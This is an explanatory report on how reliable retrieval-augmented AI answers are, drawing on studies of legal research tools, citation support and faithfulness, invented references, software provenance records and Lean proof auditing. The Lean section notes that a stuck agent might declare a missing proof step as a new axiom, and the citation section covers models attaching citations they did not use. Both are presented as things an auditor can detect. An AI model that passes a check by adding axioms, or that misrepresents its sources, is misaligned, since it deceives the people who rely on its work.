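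The model may misread what it retrieves. A section of Michigan law mentions the food stamp program but only authorises sharing information with the US Department of Agriculture. STARA, a research tool, found this section and treated it as permission to deduct money.

Finally, the answer may go beyond the document. An assistant could read West Virginia's statute correctly and then add a cap on each deduction that the statute doesn't contain.

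A better search engine would help with the Alaska error but not the Michigan one. To improve a system, developers need to know which kind of failure causes its wrong answers.

### Missing evidence and misused evidence

Joren, Zhang and colleagues devised a way to separate the two in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

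Checking whether a retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it while a user is waiting. On 115 difficult examples labelled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time. But sufficient text can still be false, as when a repealed statute gives a definite answer that no longer applies.

If a share $s$ of questions comes with sufficient text, the system's overall accuracy is

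$$A = s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0$$

where $a_1$ is its accuracy when the text is sufficient and $a_0$ its accuracy when it isn't. Suppose $s$ is 50%, $a_1$ is 80% and $a_0$ is 40%, so that $A$ is 60%. A search engine that always found sufficient text would raise accuracy to 80%. The remaining errors would all come from how the model uses the text.

Joren and colleagues tested three large 2024 models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a smaller one on three sets of about 500 general-knowledge questions each. In one set, 55.4% of the questions came with text that was insufficient to answer them. The larger models did well when the text was sufficient, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

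The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. They had learned some of the answers in training and could guess others, such as those to yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the text supplied one missing fact and the model had already learned the rest. An assistant that declined whenever its documents were insufficient would therefore give many fewer correct answers.

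Adding documents made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, since a model that now has the answer should give it. But the models also answered many questions wrongly when the documents didn't contain enough information. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text in the input may raise a model's confidence.

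Combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right gave better results. A simple statistical model used both to predict errors, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. This is Chow's rule with a better estimate of the chance of error. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%.

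Newer models still have trouble when the right source is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested this with US court opinions. When a court cites an earlier case, it often adds the case's holding, the legal point that the earlier court decided. The CaseHOLD benchmark removes the holding, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. The models did no searching, so the test measures only what they do after a search has missed the right source.

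Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these 1,670 items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, did worst, but the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 still picked a wrong holding in 81%. When the right holding was present, each model wrongly chose "none" less than 8% of the time. Demir ran inexpensive models with little reasoning, so the strongest assistants may be better at noticing when the right holding is missing.

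Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no right one, but it also declined 26% of the items that did. A more useful arrangement was to accept Gemini's answer only when a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option, and to send the rest to a person. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, and raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs $k$ times as much as an unnecessary review, the second model is worth using when

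$$18.4k + 3.0 > 9.4k + 12.7, \quad\text{or}\quad k > 1.08$$

Demir knows of no measurement of $k$ for legal research. A wrong citation can lead to court sanctions, and a review takes a lawyer a few minutes, so $k$ is surely well above 1.08 for anything that goes to a court.

### Commercial legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases promoted RAG as a near-complete solution to invented law. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents.

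The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions they already knew would cause trouble. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

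Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 41% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one in six, but was accurate on only about a fifth because 62% of its answers were incomplete. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

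A tool can lower its hallucination rate by answering less often. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 21% of its responses, Westlaw's tool in 45% and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half. Magesh and colleagues found that when the last two, both Thomson Reuters tools, did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Length also matters, because an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If each statement has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 statements has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 16 statements has a 28% chance. Length could explain much of the difference between the two tools' hallucination rates, but probably not all of it.

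The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary, which made it less likely to decline to answer. The commercial tools also differ from GPT-4 in other ways that their makers don't disclose.

When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI retrieved a real case whose plaintiff was called William Luther. This was a retrieval error, but the tool then made up a connection between the case and the judge. More often, the tools found a relevant case and misstated it. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it attributed the defendant company's announcement to the court. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision that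 struck it down.

In all of these misreadings, the retrieved case was real and on the right topic. Most search engines rank documents by how similar their text is to the question, but a court opinion also contains the losing side's arguments, the lower court's reasoning and rules the court is about to reject. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. These factors have very little effect on how similar two passages look.

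The tools sometimes did well. One question assumed that a six-year time limit applied to lawsuits over retaliatory firing. Lexis+ AI explained that Congress had since changed the statute, and cited the updated section.

### Tests of newer tools

The products in that study are now more than two years old. In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave about 200 questions from US law firms to ChatGPT with web search and to three legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports similar accuracy for the legal tools (78% to 81%) and ChatGPT (80%). All four retrieved documents, so the test compares curated databases with the open web. The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the most recent information.

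Lawyers working without AI scored 69% on a measure that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products. Vals AI thinks this is partly because the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which left out some points graders were looking for.

Vals AI let companies withdraw from its benchmark before publication. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that vLex, the maker of the tool Vincent AI, withdrew, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. The published scores, which include none from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, may therefore come from companies that expected to do well.

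Afane and colleagues tested newer products from both companies in a study published in March 2026. The study covers tools that compare the laws of all fifty states, so it isn't a repeat of the 2024 test. Its 1,647 yes-or-no questions came from tables of state unemployment insurance law that attorneys at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
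|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that it found. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often and was only slightly more accurate than a system that always answers yes. It accepts only 300 characters of input, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the explanation for each question. Lexis+ AI accepted the full text but missed most of the laws. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

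Unlike an ordinary search engine, STARA splits a state's code into provisions and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and parent sections a reader would need. A keyword filter can remove clearly irrelevant provisions, and a language model then judges every one that is left. This suits questions where the answer may be that no such law exists. But it is slow, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states if it runs one task at a time.

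The attorneys had missed many laws too. Of the 181 cases where STARA's answer was yes but the official tables listed no, STARA was right in 135. Another 44 were reasoning errors, many involving rules that were still printed in the code but applied only to old claims, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years beginning before October 2000. In the other two, STARA cited a law from the wrong state.

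STARA also missed 69 laws that the tables listed. More than a third of these misses came from two questions on which states word their laws so differently that the keyword filter sometimes removed the relevant provision. STARA missed other rules because they were in regulations and it had searched only statutes.

The corrected score of 92% can't be compared with the commercial tools' scores, because Afane and colleagues rechecked the whole benchmark only for STARA. For three questions, they checked every system's disputed "yes" answers. STARA was right in 7 of 9, Lexis+ AI in 3 of 8 and Westlaw's tool in 5 of 47. If the same share of Westlaw's 596 disputed answers were right, its accuracy would rise by only about four points. The large gap between STARA and the commercial tools therefore seems real, at least for unemployment law, even though people involved in building STARA ran the test.

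### When people use the tools

A tool's error rate alone doesn't show how it affects legal work, because a lawyer can catch some of the errors before they do harm. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this effect with law students. They used the 2024 version of Vincent AI, a RAG tool, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering but did not retrieve legal sources. Each of 127 students completed two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, in random order (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The assignments were typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as a client email, a memo or an analysis of a complaint.

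Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives gains of 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. Only o1-preview clearly improved the depth of the legal analysis, but graders found 11 hallucinations in work done with it, compared with 3 for Vincent AI. LLRX describes Vincent AI's rate as roughly the same as that of students without AI.

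Hallucinations were rare in both groups, each with about 250 assignments. If the two tools were equally likely to cause them, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The tools also differed in more than retrieval, since Vincent AI supplies ready-made prompts and runs on a different model. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with a reasoning model, as newer legal tools already do.

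Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a later trial, also co-authored by Schwarcz, with about 100 students. AI improved their overall performance by nearly 60%, and the recent tools led to better work than earlier models had. Current tools can therefore probably provide larger gains than the 2024 tools did.

Errors still get past the people who are supposed to check for them. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One case can't establish how common this is, but it shows that the problem did not end with the products of 2024.

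### Medicine

Answers to medical questions can go wrong at the same four points. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a six-year-old, and the search returns a guideline for adults. The guideline covers the right topic but doesn't answer the question. A model could misread the adult dose as a general one. It could also scale the dose down by the child's weight. That goes beyond the guideline and may be wrong, because children don't always process a drug as adults do.

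The assistant needs to notice when the right guideline is missing. Demir cites a 2026 comparison by Du and colleagues in which most of the models tested struggled to recognise that the correct medical answer was absent. Demir found the same weakness with court holdings, so it doesn't seem to be limited to law.

However, the error rates from law don't carry over to medicine. A guideline is only a recommendation, so a model can read it correctly and still give a patient bad advice. The legal benchmarks also have no equivalent of a patient's age, other medicines or kidney function, any of which can change the right answer under the same guideline.

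The assistant should be more willing to decline when a mistake would do more harm. Joren and colleagues say a system might use a much stricter threshold for medicine than for creative writing. In Chow's terms, if a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as sending the parent to a pharmacist, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.1%. None of the legal tools came close to that reliability.

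### Technical standards

The exact wording of a technical standard can decide whether a product or building complies. Many standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An assistant that paraphrases one as the other changes what an engineer must do, even if the two sound the same to most readers. Numbers also depend on the definitions around them. A reader can't apply a minimum stair width, for example, without knowing whether to measure between the walls or between the handrails.

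An assistant answering from a code or standard needs the edition that applies where the user is. A building code usually binds a builder only once a state or city has adopted it, often with local changes. If a city still enforces an older edition, an assistant that retrieves the newest one may give the wrong answer, even though the document is genuine and current. The assistant should therefore ask for the user's location if the user hasn't given it.

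Models answer legal questions more reliably for some places than for others. LLRX describes a study by Curran and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same legal scenarios in 2024 and changed only the location. The models hallucinated in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. LLRX attributes such differences to training data that covers large jurisdictions much better than small ones. Models are likely to have the same problem with local building rules, which is a good reason to retrieve the rules instead of relying on what the models learned in training.

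An assistant may not be able to retrieve technical standards. Many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies, and a licence that lets an engineer read a standard may not allow anyone to load it into a shared search index or reproduce long passages. An assistant without access has only free previews, summaries by other people and old editions that someone has put online. A search engine will return these because they are easy to find and look relevant.

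The legal studies give some idea of what happens when a system can search only part of the relevant material. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on articles by the company's own lawyers, not on cases and statutes, which Magesh and colleagues say is why so many of its answers were incomplete. STARA missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because they were in regulations or policy documents outside its collection. The second failure is worse for the user because the system confidently reports that there is no such rule, whereas an incomplete answer looks incomplete.

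When an assistant can't read a standard, it can still name the standard, the edition the user's city has adopted and, if a public table of contents shows it, the relevant section. The user can then look up the exact requirement in a licensed copy or at a library. This is safer than reconstructing a table of permitted loads from memory, and it sends the user to the text an inspector will use.

### Sending users to an official page or number

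The simplest way for an assistant to defer to a source is to refer the user to it without reading it first. When someone asks where to vote, an assistant can send them to the official election page. When someone seems to be in danger of suicide, it can give the number of a verified crisis line. The developer chooses these destinations in advance, so the model doesn't have to summarise a list of polling places or recall a phone number.

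When an assistant gives a fixed referral, it doesn't risk misreading a document or going beyond it, but the referral can still fail. The assistant has to recognise when a referral is needed, which is easy if a user asks for a crisis line and much harder if they only hint at what they are planning. It also has to choose the right destination, since a US number may be useless to someone in London. And somebody has to keep the list of pages and numbers current.

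For voting questions, a referral can be better than an ordinary answer because polling places and deadlines vary by address and can change shortly before an election. Following the referral takes a minute, but a wrong answer may keep someone from voting. By Chow's rule, the assistant should therefore refer the user even when it is fairly sure of the answer.

The same reasoning doesn't justify referring everyone. A student writing an essay about voting systems needs an explanation, not a link to a polling place finder. Jev's results in the court holding test illustrate the problem, since the model that made the fewest wrong picks also turned away a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. Someone evaluating a referral rule therefore has to measure how often it misses people who need a referral and how often it interrupts people who don't. For a crisis line, the most important result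 is whether people get help, which can't be determined from the assistant's replies alone.

### When retrieval helps

Retrieval can also make an answer worse. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *R3AG*, point out that if a model already knows the answer, extra documents may only add noise. They distinguish relevant documents from useful ones, because a document on the right topic can contain conflicting information that misleads the model. For each question, their system chooses among several search engines or skips the search. They train it on both the quality of the retrieved documents and whether the final answer was right. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, it outperformed the best single search engine on general-knowledge questions.

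The evidence on stronger models covers several generations of systems, and few of the studies compared a system with retrieval to one without it:

| Systems | Tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, GPT-4 | March–May 2024 | Legal tools against a model without documents | 17% to 33% hallucinated, against 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | The same models with and without documents | More correct answers, fewer refusals |
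| Vincent AI, o1-preview | Late 2024 | Students with a RAG tool against students with a reasoning model | 3 hallucinations against 11 |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT | July 2025 | Legal databases against web search | 78% to 81% accurate, against 80% |
| Westlaw AI, Lexis+ AI, STARA | Published March 2026 | Commercial tools against a specialised research tool | 58% and 64% accurate, against 83% |

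Only the comparison by Joren and colleagues tests the same models with and without documents, so it is the best evidence that retrieval itself helps. However, its questions were about general knowledge and its models are two years old. The legal results also suggest that retrieval helps, but with less certainty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on particular tasks.

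The kinds of failure vary less between studies than the percentages do. Retrieval worked best when one document contained the answer and the model only had to find it and repeat it accurately. It worked much less well when the answer depended on a document's legal status, on combining rules from many places, or on noticing that no rule existed. STARA's results suggest that a system can handle the last two much better if it reads every provision that might apply, along with its definitions, instead of a handful of close matches.

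## What can be traced and audited afterwards

An auditor who checks an assistant's work months later has to find out what the assistant relied on. If it used the time zone database to answer that a 9:00 meeting in Vancouver starts at 16:00 in London, the auditor needs to know which database and release it used, whether anyone had altered the copy, and which entry supports the answer. If the assistant answered from memory, the auditor has no source to trace and can only work out the time again.

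Software tools can record an artifact's identity, version and integrity automatically. Claims in a written answer are harder to trace to their support because the model writes the citations as well as the claims.

### Whether a source supports a statement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for whether passages support a statement. A statement $s$, read as of a given time, is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if a generic reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". If the system supplies $P$ with the statement, the paper's term for the statement is "attributable to identified sources".

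The reader first has to fill in what the statement leaves out. In the paper's example, a chatbot says "he was 25 years old", which in context means that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* was released. A Wikipedia paragraph supports this by giving Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The test deliberately excludes the quality of the source.

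Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this into two scores that a program can compute. They use a model $\phi$ that returns 1 if a text implies a statement and 0 if it doesn't. If statement $s_i$ cites the set of passages $C_i$, then

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

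Citation recall is the average over all statements in the answer. Citation precision is the average over all citations. A citation $c$ scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and $c$ is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. It is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

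Suppose an assistant has retrieved a notice that Vancouver stays seven hours behind UTC this winter (A), a page saying that London uses UTC in winter (B), and a travel guide to both cities (C). Its answer contains four statements:

| Statement | Cites | Recall | Score of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver is seven hours behind UTC this winter. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| A 9:00 meeting there starts at 16:00 in London. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 1, B: 1, C: 0 |
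| Seattle has made the same change. | A | 0 | A: 0 |
| Some calendar programs still show the old time. | none | 0 | none |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The second statement needs both A and B, but not the travel guide. The last statement scores zero even if it is true.

If the assistant had also cited another page saying that London uses UTC in winter, the precision rule would wrongly mark both pages as irrelevant, because either could be removed without loss. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't handle partial support properly. They also found that an answer can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they also measure correctness and fluency.

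### Whether the model used the source

A model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then look for a document to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced what the model wrote. The two scores above test only for support.

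Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by copying short phrases from a model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", into other documents and asking the questions again. The model, Command R+, which was built to give cited answers, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it.

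In a third version, the altered document was one that the answer already cited for something else, and the model cited it in 55% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, 2026) showed that such a figure means little without a control. When they repeated this version without planting anything, their model cited the document every time, because they had selected documents that it cited.

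Khan and Bhuyan's main result comes from relevant but uncited passages, where the control rate is zero. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Extra training that rewarded only correct answers did not reduce the problem.

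These experiments show that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but the answers didn't necessarily come from memory. The model may have used the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation.

A supporting source is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. Whether the model used that source matters more when the source turns out to be wrong and someone has to find every answer that relied on it. A log of retrieved documents narrows the search, but it includes documents the model didn't use. The auditor can remove a document and ask the same question again. If the answer changes, the document probably mattered. If it doesn't, the model may have drawn the same fact from another document or from its training.

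### How often citations hold up

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or doesn't suit the user's situation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, points out that an ordinary reference list addresses only the first problem, and not always reliably.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the largest test of whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. SourceCheckup splits each answer into statements and has a model check them against the cited sources. Across seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half of its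 answers were not fully supported.

The unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. Some questions may have had poor search results.

Stanford HAI reported that in an earlier version of this work, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other, which is some evidence that one model can be used to check another.

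*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested a newer model on orthopaedic guidelines but checked only whether the details of each citation matched the record in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Only 49.34% of citations were fully correct. The errors ranged from small typing mistakes to seriously wrong details, so some of the incorrect citations were still usable. Nobody checked whether the correctly cited papers supported the recommendations, and one medical student graded each answer.

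References can give readers more confidence than they should. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of American and Dutch doctors, checking the references gave doctors a sense of security. That is reasonable if they read the cited passage, but they learn very little about the claim if they only recognise the name of a respected journal or website.

### Invented references

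Models that cite from memory often make sources up. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for citations and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of them. The models averaged only 38% accuracy when judging whether a citation was real, so an auditor should look references up instead of asking a model.

Many invented references end up in published papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives of scientific papers. Some real references fail to match, for example because of odd formatting, so the researchers counted only the increase over the share that failed before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the increase was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mainly social science. They estimate that the four archives would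 gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there when a journal published the paper.

A Columbia University team led by Maxim Topaz checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and found 4,046 fabricated ones from just over three years, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). That is much lower than the estimate by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who estimated 8,140 for the same archive in August 2025 alone.

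The methods explain at least part of this difference. The Columbia team filtered out doubtful cases and counted a reference as fabricated only if the team could not find it in any of four databases. The other estimate is a statistical excess, so it can't be used to identify which references are fake. The true total is uncertain, but both estimates show a steep rise. In the Columbia audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The team notes that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, may have contributed. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

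AI-invented material may be becoming less common in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases by late November 2026, with 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

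But the recent quarters may be incomplete. These figures imply about 944 cases from before 2026, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in the last days of 2025. Charlotin has apparently added many older cases since then. The database also leaves out any fake citation that no court noticed.

An auditor has to get the cited original from an independent source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of invented citations, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) reports that when the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains how to check citations against court records with free tools from the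 nonprofit Free Law Project.

Even a search of a legal database can turn up a fake citation, because judges quote fake citations in decisions that criticise them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis is adding a notice to these decisions to warn that they refer to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

### Records for software

When an assistant installs a library, the tools it uses can leave much better evidence than a written citation.

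| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Which exact version of each package the project selected | Whether those versions are safe |
| Hash | That a file is identical to the one somebody recorded | Whether the recorded file was safe |
| Signature | That someone with a particular key or account signed the file | Whether that person was honest and kept control of the key |
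| Software bill of materials | Which components the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete |
| SLSA build record | Which source code and build system produced the file | Whether the source code is safe |

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a program depends on, including the packages that those packages need. Most lockfiles also store a hash of each package, a short string computed from the package's contents. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so the installer can detect a package that someone altered after the project first recorded it, but not one that was already malicious at that point.

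A hash is little use if it comes from the same website as the file, because an attacker who controls the site can replace both. Checking a signature would reveal the replacement unless the attacker has the signing key. Neither helps when a malicious release comes through the official channel, as in the attack on LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components in a format that programs can read. It usually accompanies the finished product, so a customer can see what is inside, whereas developers use a lockfile to install packages.

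SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how a package was made. At its first build level, the supplier provides a record of the build. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building. This makes it hard to swap the finished package for one built from different code. But if an attacker gets malicious code into the source, the package will be malicious even though the record of its build is accurate.

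These records cover what went into a program, not why. If an agent read a library's code and then wrote its own version, the lockfile won't list the library. Only a log of the agent's session would show the connection, and many projects don't keep one.

### When someone finds a flaw later

Security advisories list the name and affected versions of a flawed package. A scanner can compare these with a lockfile or an SBOM and warn everyone who uses the package. If the charity's program reads bank statements with a maintained library, the treasurer can get these warnings automatically. If the assistant wrote its own code with the same mistake, no advisory will cover it, so this kind of scanner won't find it.

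When a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, became public in December 2021, companies with good inventories could look the library up by name, but copies that developers had bundled inside other packages were harder to find. Generated code is harder still to find, because it may follow the library's logic without sharing any of its text. When an assistant copies or closely follows a library function, it should therefore leave a comment naming the library and version, so that people can at least search for the name.

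New code may not have the flaw, as Cloudflare said of vinext. Scanners also often warn about parts of a library that a program never calls, so some warnings about dependencies are false alarms. But someone has to examine the new code to know that it is safe.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for manufacturers that sell products with digital elements, including software, in the EU. They must take due care that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't make the product insecure, and they must draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to its maintainer, deal with it in their own product, and give the maintainer any fix they write.

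The Act's reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. From then, manufacturers have 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't cover the charity's program for its own accounts, because nobody is putting it on the market.

Replacing a library with generated code removes an entry from the software bill of materials (SBOM), but the manufacturer is still responsible for the product's security. It also no longer has an outside maintainer who might find a flaw first or supply a fix.

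### What Lean records about a proof

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom that the proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary Mathlib theorem depends on at most three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known not to be empty.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together.

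If any theorem in the chain has a gap, even in a distant file, the list of axioms also includes `sorryAx`. An agent that gets stuck might instead declare the missing step as a new axiom. Lean would accept the proof, but the new axiom would appear in the list under its own name. Proofs that run compiled code to check a large calculation also add an axiom, because the user then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

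The list wouldn't reveal a misleading definition such as `IsPrime`, since a definition isn't an axiom.

A finished proof also contains the name of every lemma it applies, and a program can extract these names. An auditor therefore doesn't have to rely on the model's own account of its sources, as they would with a written answer. But as in software, an auditor can't use these names to trace ideas that were reused without a call. If an agent studies a Mathlib proof and rewrites it without calling the original theorem, the new proof doesn't show where the idea came from.

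### Credit and disclosure

Reused code normally comes with its licence. Many open-source licences let anyone copy the code if they keep the copyright notice, and some require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. A model can reproduce code from its training data without the notice or the terms, and the user may not know it has done so.

Firedrake, a project for solving equations numerically, addresses this risk in its *AI contribution policy*. It is likely to accept AI help with mechanical changes such as search and replace, but unlikely to accept AI-generated code with a substantial creative or scientific element, because it might repeat another project's code in breach of its licence. Bioconductor's *AI policy and Third Party Code* treats AI-generated code much like code copied from another project. Contributors to this collection of biology software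 must state where any substantial piece came from and confirm that its licence allows redistribution. This is difficult when the code came from a model, because the contributor usually knows only the model's name and not the name of any project the code was copied from.

Mathlib's contributors discussed disclosing AI use mainly as a way to help reviewers. In *policy proposal*, a Zulip thread from September, Rothgang (2025) suggested that contributors say when they had used AI, because people and models make different mistakes and a reviewer should look for different things. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer speaking personally, added that it would also change what feedback was useful to the author. Violeta Hernández worried that AI makes decisions the contributor may not be aware of.

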